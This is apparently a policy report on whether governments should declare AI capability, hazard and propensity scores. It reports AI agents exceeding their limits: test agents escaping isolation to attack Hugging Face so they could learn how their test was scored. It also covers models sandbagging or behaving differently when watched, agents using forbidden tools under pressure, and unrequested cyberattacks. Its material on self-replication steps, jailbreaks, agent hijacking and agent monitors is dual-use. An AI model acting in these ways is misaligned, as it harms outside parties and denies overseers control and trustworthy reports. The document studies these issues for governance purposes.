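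Regular declarations would require regular testing, which carries its own risk. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people outside their task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the agency paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls, and resumed most of its testing by 1 October. If a less careful laboratory's agents reached a rival's systems during a test, the rival might mistake the test for an attack.

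### Declaring the score or withholding it

A government that declared a high score would be announcing that it has an offensive tool. A detailed report would also show which kinds of protection still stop the system. Defenders could use that information, but attackers could also use it to avoid targets with those protections.

A low score can also be uncomfortable because an attacker might infer that the country's defenders had missed flaws that a stronger system would find. The ability to find flaws in a rival's software also helps a country find and fix flaws in its own. CSIS cites AI systems in a US government competition that found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 repairs.

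The inference is fairly weak, because defenders don't have to use their own country's models. Anyone can now run Kimi K3, and allies of the United States may get access to better systems. The inference is stronger for a country that American companies exclude. Even friendly defenders can have trouble, since Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may block legitimate work. But much of a country's security depends on things that model scores don't measure, such as how quickly organisations install updates and whether anyone is watching for intruders. Haigh's advice after Zero Energy was mostly about such measures, and he acknowledged that none of it was new.

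The case for publishing is strongest for open-weight models, which rivals can test anyway. Publishing would warn hospitals and small companies abroad about a tool that criminals can download. Ideally the warning would come before the weights are released, as it did with Kimi K3, although that left only four days to prepare.

The case for withholding a precise score is much stronger for an unreleased closed model. A government could instead tell a few other governments in confidence that a system had crossed an agreed threshold, and describe its safeguards and who has access. Some governments would refuse because this would still reveal an offensive capability. But rivals that already suspect the capability may learn more from how the state controls it than from being told it exists.

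Governments could also declare what they or their companies have done to limit a system. In October, Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its next open-weight model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. This kind of limit remains when someone downloads the model, unlike a filter on Moonshot's servers, but further training might undo it.

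The reduction was modest, since the restricted model still beat its predecessor. Nobody had independently verified the figures, but testers in other countries could check the restricted model's 81.0% once its weights were released, if Moonshot also shared the test. They would have to trust Moonshot's figure of 90.5% for the more dangerous version, because the company would have little reason to share that model.

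## Scores for self-replication and automated AI research

People use "autonomy" for two abilities. One is acting and persisting without human direction, which in the extreme case would let a system copy itself to new computers and keep running after its operators tried to shut it down. The other is doing AI research, which could speed up the development of more capable systems. METR's time horizon gives a rough indication of both. Testers can examine the ability to act and persist more directly by giving a model tasks, but the best evidence on AI research ability comes from companies' records of how their staff work.

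### Testing the steps of self-replication

RepliBench, a set of 20 tests built by UK AISI, breaks self-replication into four steps: getting the model's weights (its trained parameters), obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping that copy running. In one task, the model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two leading models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. UK AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that a model that succeeds on them may still fail in a real setting, where it would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It thought the models of that time were unlikely to manage this. Those models are much older than GPT-6 Astra, so the warning may not apply to current systems.

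An average over the steps can also mislead, because a system that fails at any one of them fails altogether. Suppose that the four steps are independent:

- A system that succeeds at each step 60% of the time completes all four about 13% of the time.
- A system that succeeds 95% of the time at two steps and 25% at the other two has the same 60% average, but completes all four only about 6% of the time.
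- If the two weak steps improve from 25% to 50%, the average rises only to 72.5%, but the chance of completing all four quadruples to about 23%.

The 2025 models resembled the second system. They were best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running. A government declaring replication results should therefore report each step separately, and foreign readers should pay most attention to the step the model performs worst. The first step is already done for an open-weight model.

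A low score would be reassuring only if the model had performed as well as it could. As with cyber tests, a model can underperform on purpose, and UK AISI found this harder to detect on complex tasks. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models had underperformed on purpose without being prompted to, and found none. But its automated monitor could have missed subtle cases, and in a few tests the models recognised that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

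### How Anthropic counts the research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development its own models perform. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it alongside figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Anthropic plans to update these figures regularly, which makes them a fairly close model for regular declarations by states.

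The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, which listed more than 60 tasks that make up AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI describes the list as a first attempt. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no human is involved.

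Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code as of May. A government with similar figures could truthfully declare 0%, 26%, over 80% or over 90%, depending on the measure it chose, and these numbers would give very different impressions of how close AI research was to full automation.

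Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, based on internal records that included Slack messages. Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise without those records. A company also has a conflict of interest when its own models rate how much work its models did. If a company switched rating models between two declarations, its score might change even if the work had not. Using the same rating model each time, and having people check a sample of its ratings, would help.

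The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. If AI were just short of being able to lead ten equal tasks, a small improvement could let it lead all ten, and the index would go from 0% to 100%. A declaration that gave the share of work at every level would be less prone to such jumps.

### Why the pace rose less than the share

Anthropic found in September that its pace of progress had not undergone a sustained doubling, even though the share of work that Claude led had risen more than 25-fold. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a project would take 100 hours of work without AI, and that AI now leads 26 of those hours and collaborates on 64.

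- If AI does its 26 hours instantly and nothing else changes, the project takes 74 hours and is 1.35 times as fast.
- If collaboration also halves the 64 hours, the project takes 42 hours and is 2.4 times as fast.
- If researchers must also wait 40 hours for experiments to run, with or without AI, the total falls from 140 hours to 82, and the project is only 1.7 times as fast.

The same 26% therefore fits a wide range of speeds, depending on how much AI helps with the rest and how long people wait for computers. Governments that mainly want to know how quickly a rival's systems will improve should ask for the pace rather than the share.

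But the pace is also hard to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the near-doubling, according to Infobae. That range includes both Anthropic's lower estimate and a true doubling. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but that share is also very uncertain. METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

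KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR could make that judgment because it had also seen a private version of the report and other internal data. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' findings that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A foreign government with only a company's public statement could not have reached these conclusions with any confidence.

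When direct tests become too easy, companies sometimes survey their staff instead. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of the autonomy tests had become too easy for the model. METR (2026) did not think the evidence adequately supported the argument, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. Even if all 16 had agreed and had been chosen at random, up to a fifth of their colleagues might have disagreed.

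By October, Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to the Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and individual employees feeling 12 times as productive does not mean the company works 12 times as fast.

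### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set this goal, wrote the definition and judged that it had met the goal. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

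The intern still needed a lot of help. Between January and July, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. iXBT put the agents' success rate on tasks of that length at 35%. If both figures described the same tasks, the agents would have succeeded without help in fewer than 18% of attempts. These rates are approximate because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

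OpenAI also calculated that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This could alarm a rival, who might picture a laboratory that had quadrupled its staff. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure more cautiously, as the amount of work handed to agents and not the number of researchers they could replace. Some of the agents' hours presumably went on failed attempts, and very little of what they wrote was high-level planning.

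Other signs suggest that the help is real. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, and one team stopped holding support sessions for colleagues with technical problems. But the company's computing power had also grown, and OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to increasingly limit its progress.

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 3.1 workdays can't be compared, even though both companies used Epoch AI's list of tasks, because Anthropic measures the share of work that AI leads and OpenAI measures how long agents run. If one company were American and the other Chinese, neither government could tell from these numbers which company was further ahead. The governments would first have to agree on a measure and on the records needed to calculate it.

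### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest case of agents using their abilities in a way nobody had authorised. OpenAI was running a cyber test with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

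Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It then shut down the system it used for training and restored it with more restrictions. Ghaffary noted in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models.

Other governments would not have known from a high cyber score that the agents might attack an uninvolved company during a test. A replication score would not have helped much either, because the agents could cause trouble without setting up permanent copies of themselves. Ability scores are reassuring about loss of control mainly when they are low, and the leading systems no longer score low.

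What happened next also shows why a declared pause could mislead. OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the same day it raised the possibility of a Critical rating for the model. Over the following week, computing power allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline. A government could truthfully declare that its most dangerous system was restricted even though AI research in its territory continued at nearly the same scale.

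### Should states declare behaviour and incidents?

If ability scores leave out what systems tend to do, a declaration could include propensity results, which measure how often a model misbehaves when given the opportunity. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters off, carried out attacks that nobody had requested in a substantial minority of simulated runs, several times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol attempted attacks but Astra never did. Both results may be right, since the situations and perhaps the versions differed. But a government that could choose between them would declare OpenAI's result.

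Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out. If testers run a model 300 times and it never misbehaves, its rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1%. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and at that rate about 300 of them would misbehave. A model that detects that it is being tested may also behave better than it does in real use.

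Incident records avoid that last problem because they cover real work. In September OpenAI said it would begin publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and disclosed six cases, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic published figures from its monitors, which check every action that agents on its main platform are about to take. In August they blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews completed work and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people each week.

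Some of the 21,000 blocked decisions may have been harmless actions that an overcautious monitor stopped, so the total doesn't necessarily equal the number of attempted escapes. A stricter monitor would block more decisions by identical agents. Counting raw incidents would therefore penalize the states that monitor most closely, and a state with no monitoring could honestly report zero. OpenAI could also have honestly reported zero for its agents' attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

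Incident records are still worth declaring, as long as states also report how many agents they monitored, what share of actions the monitors covered, and whether the operator or someone else discovered each serious case. The last item would be especially useful, because if outsiders discover most of a country's incidents, its companies probably don't have their agents under control, however few cases they report. Governments could limit the reports to serious incidents, such as an agent gaining access to another organisation's systems, to reduce disputes about what counts.

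Propensity results deserve less trust if the declaring state chose the test itself. Two governments could each write a set of test situations that offer opportunities to misbehave, keep it secret until the day of the test, and run it on the other's system under supervision. Neither would have to show how capable its system was at real research or warfare, although a system that misbehaved might reveal some of its skill in doing so.

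Governments may resist reporting incidents because they are embarrassing and an honest report can look like a confession. A rival might also suspect that a state was blaming runaway agents for an attack it had ordered. Sharing enough records to dispel that suspicion would reveal a lot about the agents' abilities. But both governments have reason to fear agents that neither controls, and a short, prompt report of a serious incident would do them less harm than letting the victim guess who was responsible.

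### Future power, and what it costs to reveal

Foreign governments can learn little about the military balance from a replication score, because a government that controls a model can copy it at will and gains nothing from the model's ability to copy itself. Persistence is a partial exception, since an agent that could stay on an adversary's computers without instructions would be useful for espionage or sabotage. Foreign governments should mainly treat the score as evidence about loss of control. A low result on the hardest steps is somewhat reassuring, but if the result is high, they also need evidence about how the system behaves.

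A research-automation score is also a poor guide to a country's current strength, because it doesn't measure the weapons or networks in which the country's armed forces use AI. It is a better guide to future power than any other score considered here, because faster research can improve every ability at once. Suppose that country A leads country B by eight months and both gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so A's lead is about 9 points. If AI then doubles A's pace and B's stays the same, after a year the lead is about 23 points, or 20 months at B's pace.

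B may not stay that far behind, since it could copy A's methods or automate its own research. But it would have to decide what to do before it knew whether the gap would last, and fear of a permanent disadvantage could push it towards preventive action. That makes a high score here the most provocative one to declare. A low score might also be one of the most useful to declare, because a rival may be acting on a mistaken belief that AI research is already automated. Anthropic's statement that none of the work it measured was at level 5 would be valuable reassurance if other governments could check it.

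Automating AI research can both raise and lower the risk of catastrophe. If systems improve faster, people have less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour, and more of the work happens without anyone reading it closely. OpenAI argues that automated researchers could also work on safety. According to Anthropic's figures for one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research, and about 12% of the power used for research that AI carried out. If work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. A state could declare this split with its automation score, although computing power used for safety does not show that the work succeeded.

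Outsiders cannot learn from a released model how its developer's staff spend their time. Even with internal data and staff interviews, METR produced only an estimate with a wide margin of error. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Such evaluators could help a government check what its companies tell it. A rival government would have little reason to trust them unless it helped choose them, and few companies would welcome inspectors chosen by a foreign competitor's government.

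The evidence behind the score is also commercially valuable. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company's redactions of METR's report in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. His argument would be stronger between rival states, since each would be helping the other's laboratories catch up.

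A government could reveal less by declaring only whether AI had raised the pace of research in its leading companies by less than half, by between half and threefold, or by more. An evaluator that both sides accepted could confirm the answer without publishing the evidence. METR could share its main conclusions freely despite the redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A similar table in a declaration would at least let a rival see what kind of evidence the state was withholding.

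## Government-backed reports that publish broad and hazard scores together

Government-backed testers in the United States, Britain and China have each published a report that contains both broad capability measures and hazard scores, so governments do not have to choose between them. A full state declaration might look much like one of these reports. The reports also provide some evidence on whether other governments could infer one kind of score if a state declared only the other.

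### Two lags for one model

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished assessing it on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed these models by about six months overall and four months on cyber.

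A reader who saw only the overall lag might have assumed that the model's cyber ability was also six months behind. An error of two months is significant in this field. UK AISI estimated in February that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, and at that pace they lengthen by about a third in two months.

The two measurements also overlap. CAISI describes 15 ability tests, four of them cyber tests, and it used 15 tests to calculate the overall index, so the index apparently includes cyber ability, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without the cyber tests, GLM-5.2 would probably have been slightly further behind overall. The list no longer includes the abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek did badly, so GLM-5.2's six-month lag and DeepSeek's eight-month lag are not strictly comparable.

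Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private software test. CAISI did try to show the model at its best. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, reproduced two of the company's published results to check for mistakes, and gave the model Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower. A government testing a rival's model could easily skip such a step, and the rival could then fairly complain.

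CAISI's results on safeguards depend heavily on how the request is worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, which do not mention a malicious purpose. A state could truthfully declare either that the model refuses most requests for cyber misuse or that it never refuses to write an exploit.

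The assessment also covers agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to redirect an AI agent that reads it. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also developed attacks specially for each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood these better than other open-weight models did, but not as well as the US models.

On biology, CAISI measured only how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail. The model answered more often and in more detail than the US models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were right. Other governments therefore can't tell whether the model's help would be useful. CAISI reports nothing on self-replication, automated AI research or persuasion.

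### Trends without names

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* as the agency's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are changing. By then UK AISI had tested more than 30 systems over two years. The report gives broad results for software tasks alongside results for particular dangers, but it has no overall index.

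| Test | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
| Open-ended biology questions (experts: 38%) | First model ahead of the experts in early 2024 | About 61% |
| Biology troubleshooting questions (experts: 44%) | First model ahead of the experts in mid-2024 | About 83% |

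UK AISI gives the last two results relative to the experts' scores, and the percentages here are calculated from those figures. It also found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus if they had AI as well as the internet. Active Site found no such clear advantage in its trial, in which novices did the laboratory work themselves.

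In its safeguards tests, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. But the effort required rose. Its experts needed ten minutes to get biological help from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

UK AISI does not name any model or company it tested. Its charts show the best result so far in each field, so readers cannot tell which country built the leading system, or whether the best model at hacking was also the best at biology. The report is therefore almost useless for judging the military balance, but much more useful to a health ministry or power company that wants to know what the most capable systems can do, whoever built them.

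States could borrow this format. Several governments could give their results to a tester they all trusted, which would publish only the highest score for each danger. If only the United States and China took part, though, each would know that any score higher than its own belonged to the other. Anonymity would work better with five or six participants, but only if several had systems near the frontier.

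### Coloured zones and risk bands in China

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, names all 18 models it tests, including American ones from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gives their results on 12 tests of general ability and then assesses seven dangers. For most of these dangers, it places models in a green, yellow or red zone. Yellow means a model needs stronger protection and controlled release, and red means its developer should suspend development or release.

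No model reached the red zone, and none reached the yellow zone for cyberattack. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and a few reasoning models were in it for self-replication or deception. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. It also found that safety scores on cyberattack, persuasion and collusion between agents were gradually falling in newer models. All of these models predate 10 July 2025, so the ratings do not show how current systems would score.

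The zones are useful because each one corresponds to an action the developer should take. But this could make a government's testers reluctant to report red, since they would be calling for a halt to a system their own country's companies had paid to build.

Some of the laboratory's labels could mislead a foreign reader. Its category for "uncontrolled AI R&D" covers models that appear to follow their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. A reader could confuse this with the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish on how much research AI can do. The laboratory's tests of hazardous biological and chemical knowledge also combine what a model knows with how often it refuses to answer. A model could therefore look safer because it knows less or because it refuses more, and refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model.

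| | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Shanghai AI Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the models | Yes | No | Yes |
| General ability | One index | Software tasks | 12 tests |
| Cyber ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological ability | No | Yes | Yes, partly mixed with refusals |
| Self-replication | No | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Refusals in biology and chemistry |
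| Harmful tendencies | No | Search for deliberate underperformance | Dishonesty and deliberate underperformance |

CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab both use UK AISI's Inspect platform for at least some of their agent tests, so American and Chinese officials who wanted to compare testing methods would already have a tool in common.

CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, also tests AI models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, by the political scientist Jeff Ding, reports results from July 2025 for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. These appear to be tests of coding models. Ding, who follows Chinese AI closely, missed these tests at first and concluded that CAICT's testing was narrowing.

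CAICT often means something different by danger. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and it called this a new type of "content security risk". US officials would have little interest in that figure. CAICT also anonymises most of its reported results, including those for a 2025 model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to elicit it.

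For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. A company that expects a bad result might simply not register. ChinAI also cites an interview in which the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan said that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular adversarial testing and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. If so, Beijing may have no hazard scores for some of its leading systems and would have to obtain them before declaring them.

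### How closely the scores move together

If broad and hazard scores always rose together, a state could declare one and other governments could work out the second. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow each other, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, the points on a chart of the two scores form a straight upward line, while at 0, no straight line helps to predict one score from the other.

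Even when broad and hazard scores are strongly correlated, predicting one from the other is less accurate than people tend to expect. As an example, assume that models' hazard scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and that a state declares a broad score two standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow the usual bell curve and their correlation is r, the best guess for the hazard score is 50 + r × 2 × 15, and the standard deviation of the error is 15 × √(1 − r²).

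| Correlation | Best guess | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 77 | 64 to 90 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 40 to 90 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 24 to 82 |

If the correlation were 0.9, a rival could infer from the broad score that the hazard score was well above average, but not whether it was 65 or 90. At a correlation of 0.1, the broad score would be almost no help.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives enough results for a rough calculation of real correlations. It lists scores for GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. Across these five models, the scores on CAISI's hacking challenges correlate with the other tests as follows:

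| Test | Correlation with the hacking challenges |
|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | 0.97 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 0.89 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 0.83 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.82 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 0.68 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 0.47 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 0.22 |

Five models are far too few to give precise correlations, and CAISI partly estimated DeepSeek's hacking score. But the correlations vary enough to show that a broad measure's usefulness for predicting hacking scores depends on which tests it contains. PortBench predicts them well, probably because hacking and rewriting software both require long stretches of careful programming. The last two mathematics tests predict them poorly, at least partly because every model scored 95% or more, so their results barely differed.

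Two tests of the same danger can also give different results. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the hacking challenges, 70.5% to 65.6%, though the difference could be chance. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored much higher, 57.2% to 40.7%. A rival that knew only one of these cyber scores could easily misjudge the other.

The relationship between general and cyber ability can also change over time. In its Trends Report, UK AISI put open models four months behind closed ones on a broad index from Artificial Analysis, and up to eight months behind on METR's time horizon. It suggested that the gaps may differ because companies behind the frontier focus more on popular benchmarks, or because open models have more trouble with long tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the lag on cyber tasks was six to ten months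 through most of 2025, but four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In 2025, open models seem to have been at least as far behind on cyber as on general ability. By June 2026, CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber than overall. These comparisons use different tests, so the size of the shift is uncertain. But a government that assumed in 2026 that Chinese open models were still weaker on cyber than in other areas would have underestimated GLM-5.2's cyber ability. The cyber lag would be an equally unreliable guide to ability in biology or persuasion.

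A short lag can still mean a large gap in ability. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on cyber, but the frontier had risen so quickly in those months that the model's 21.4% on ExploitBench was little more than a third of Mythos Preview's score. Kimi K3 launched a month later and was still far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

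### Models that break the pattern

A correlation calculated from past models reflects how developers trained those models, so it may not hold for a model trained differently. Shanghai AI Lab's general results include an example, Alibaba's QwQ-32b, which the company built for step-by-step reasoning. It scored 70% on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. But on GAIA, which tests how well an AI agent completes everyday tasks with tools such as web search, QwQ-32b scored 8.5%, compared with 34.6% for GPT-4o.

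The correlation between these two tests is about 0.55 across all 21 sets of results in the laboratory's table, which include some models twice because the laboratory tested them with reasoning on and off. A straight line fitted to the results predicts a GAIA score of about 38% for QwQ-32b, more than four times its actual score. Neither test measures a danger, but a government could make a similar mistake if it inferred a model's skill at autonomous hacking from its mathematics score.

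The opposite mistake, underestimating a specialised model, would be more dangerous. UK AISI found that larger models are generally more persuasive, but that training a model specifically to persuade raised persuasiveness more than extra size did. Small open models trained this way can rival much larger ones. A state could declare a modest general score while its propaganda office used a small model as persuasive as the best in the world.

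Developers can also leave certain material out of the training data. UK AISI cites early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, although it is unclear how precise or effective the method is. Moonshot announced in October that it had left cyber-related data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to The Indian Express. A rival that judged a filtered model's danger from its general score would overestimate that danger. The developer could prove the rival wrong only by letting someone test for the hazard directly.

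The instructions and software around a model can change its hazard score even when the model stays the same. In two weeks, UK AISI's staff improved both for one leading model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version needed only about 13% as much text processing to match the earlier version's results. A cyber unit would have much longer than two weeks to make such improvements, and the model's declared general score would not reflect them.

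### Does ability predict behaviour?

General ability seems to be a very poor guide to propensity. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents tasks along with a safe tool and a harmful one. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and explained the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish only by breaking the rule. The agent then received up to 12 messages that put increasing pressure on it, for example by shortening its deadline or threatening to replace it.

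The tools were simulated, so the models did not need the dangerous abilities themselves. Sehwag and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%, although both were among the leading models of their time. Across the models tested, the correlation between this rate and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was about 0.10. General ability by that measure would explain about 1% of the variation in behaviour.

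LMArena ratings partly reflect which answers people enjoy reading, so a better measure of ability might show a stronger relationship. The scenarios are also extreme, since real tasks usually have a safe solution. Still, the test shows that a declared propensity score could easily mislead. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent names but kept the warnings, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

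In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that such relationships can depend on which models testers include. They combined two knowledge tests into an ability score and compared it with how often models avoided committing blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios.

| Models | Correlation of ability with safe behaviour |
|---|---|
| First 21 | −0.44 |
| 19 others | +0.07 |
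| All 40 | −0.16 |

A government might have concluded from the first group that more capable models behave worse, but the second group shows almost no relationship. Wang and colleagues could not rule out that the change was due to chance. In another comparison, a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models became +0.02 across 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Few countries have even seven frontier models, so a correlation calculated from one country's declarations would mean very little.

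Some safety tests also favour weak models. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. The model rated safest of the 18 tested was Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. In another test, R-Judge, models must identify unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, which Wang and colleagues found was higher than the scores of five of the 21 models.

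General ability is also a poor predictor of how well safeguards work. UK AISI found that scores on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and that resistance depended mainly on how much work developers had put into it. Scores on another safeguard test are a better guide. Among 19 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72, after adjusting for general knowledge, between AgentHarm and a separate test that also measures whether a model complies with harmful requests.

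### Inferring the score a state left out

A government that declared only a high general score would still reveal much about its cyber ability. Rivals would assume that the system was good at hacking, particularly if the general score included long programming tasks, and they would probably be right. Adding a cyber score would reveal less than officials might fear, and it could help a country whose developers had deliberately limited that ability. The main exception is an unreleased system trained specially for hacking, whose general score could be much less impressive than its cyber score.

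A general score is a weaker basis for inferring biological risk. Models have become better at answering biology questions as their other abilities have improved, so a rival could reasonably expect a very capable general model to do well on a written biology test. But the rival could not infer how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory, because even scores on biology tests have been a poor guide to that. A low general score is fairly reassuring about dangers that require many skills at once, such as self-replication, but much less reassuring about the dangers of a specialised biology or persuasion model.

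A high hazard score is better evidence of general ability than a low one. A system that can attack a large, well-protected network almost certainly has strong programming skills, so a state that declared this ability would also reveal something about its wider technical progress. A low cyber score could come from a weak system, filtered training data, or deliberate underperformance. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much further behind in hacking than in mathematics, so a rival that judged Chinese AI by hacking alone would have underestimated it.

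## How a rival government would read a declared score

A declared score could calm a government that had feared something worse, or alarm one that had not realised how fast a rival was improving. Political scientists have studied both effects for older weapons. Which effect a score has depends largely on whether the government believes it and what that government expects to happen next.

### Why a bare declaration may change nothing

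War destroys things both sides want, so there is usually some settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995) concluded in *Rationalist explanations for war* that states sometimes fail to find one for essentially two reasons. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

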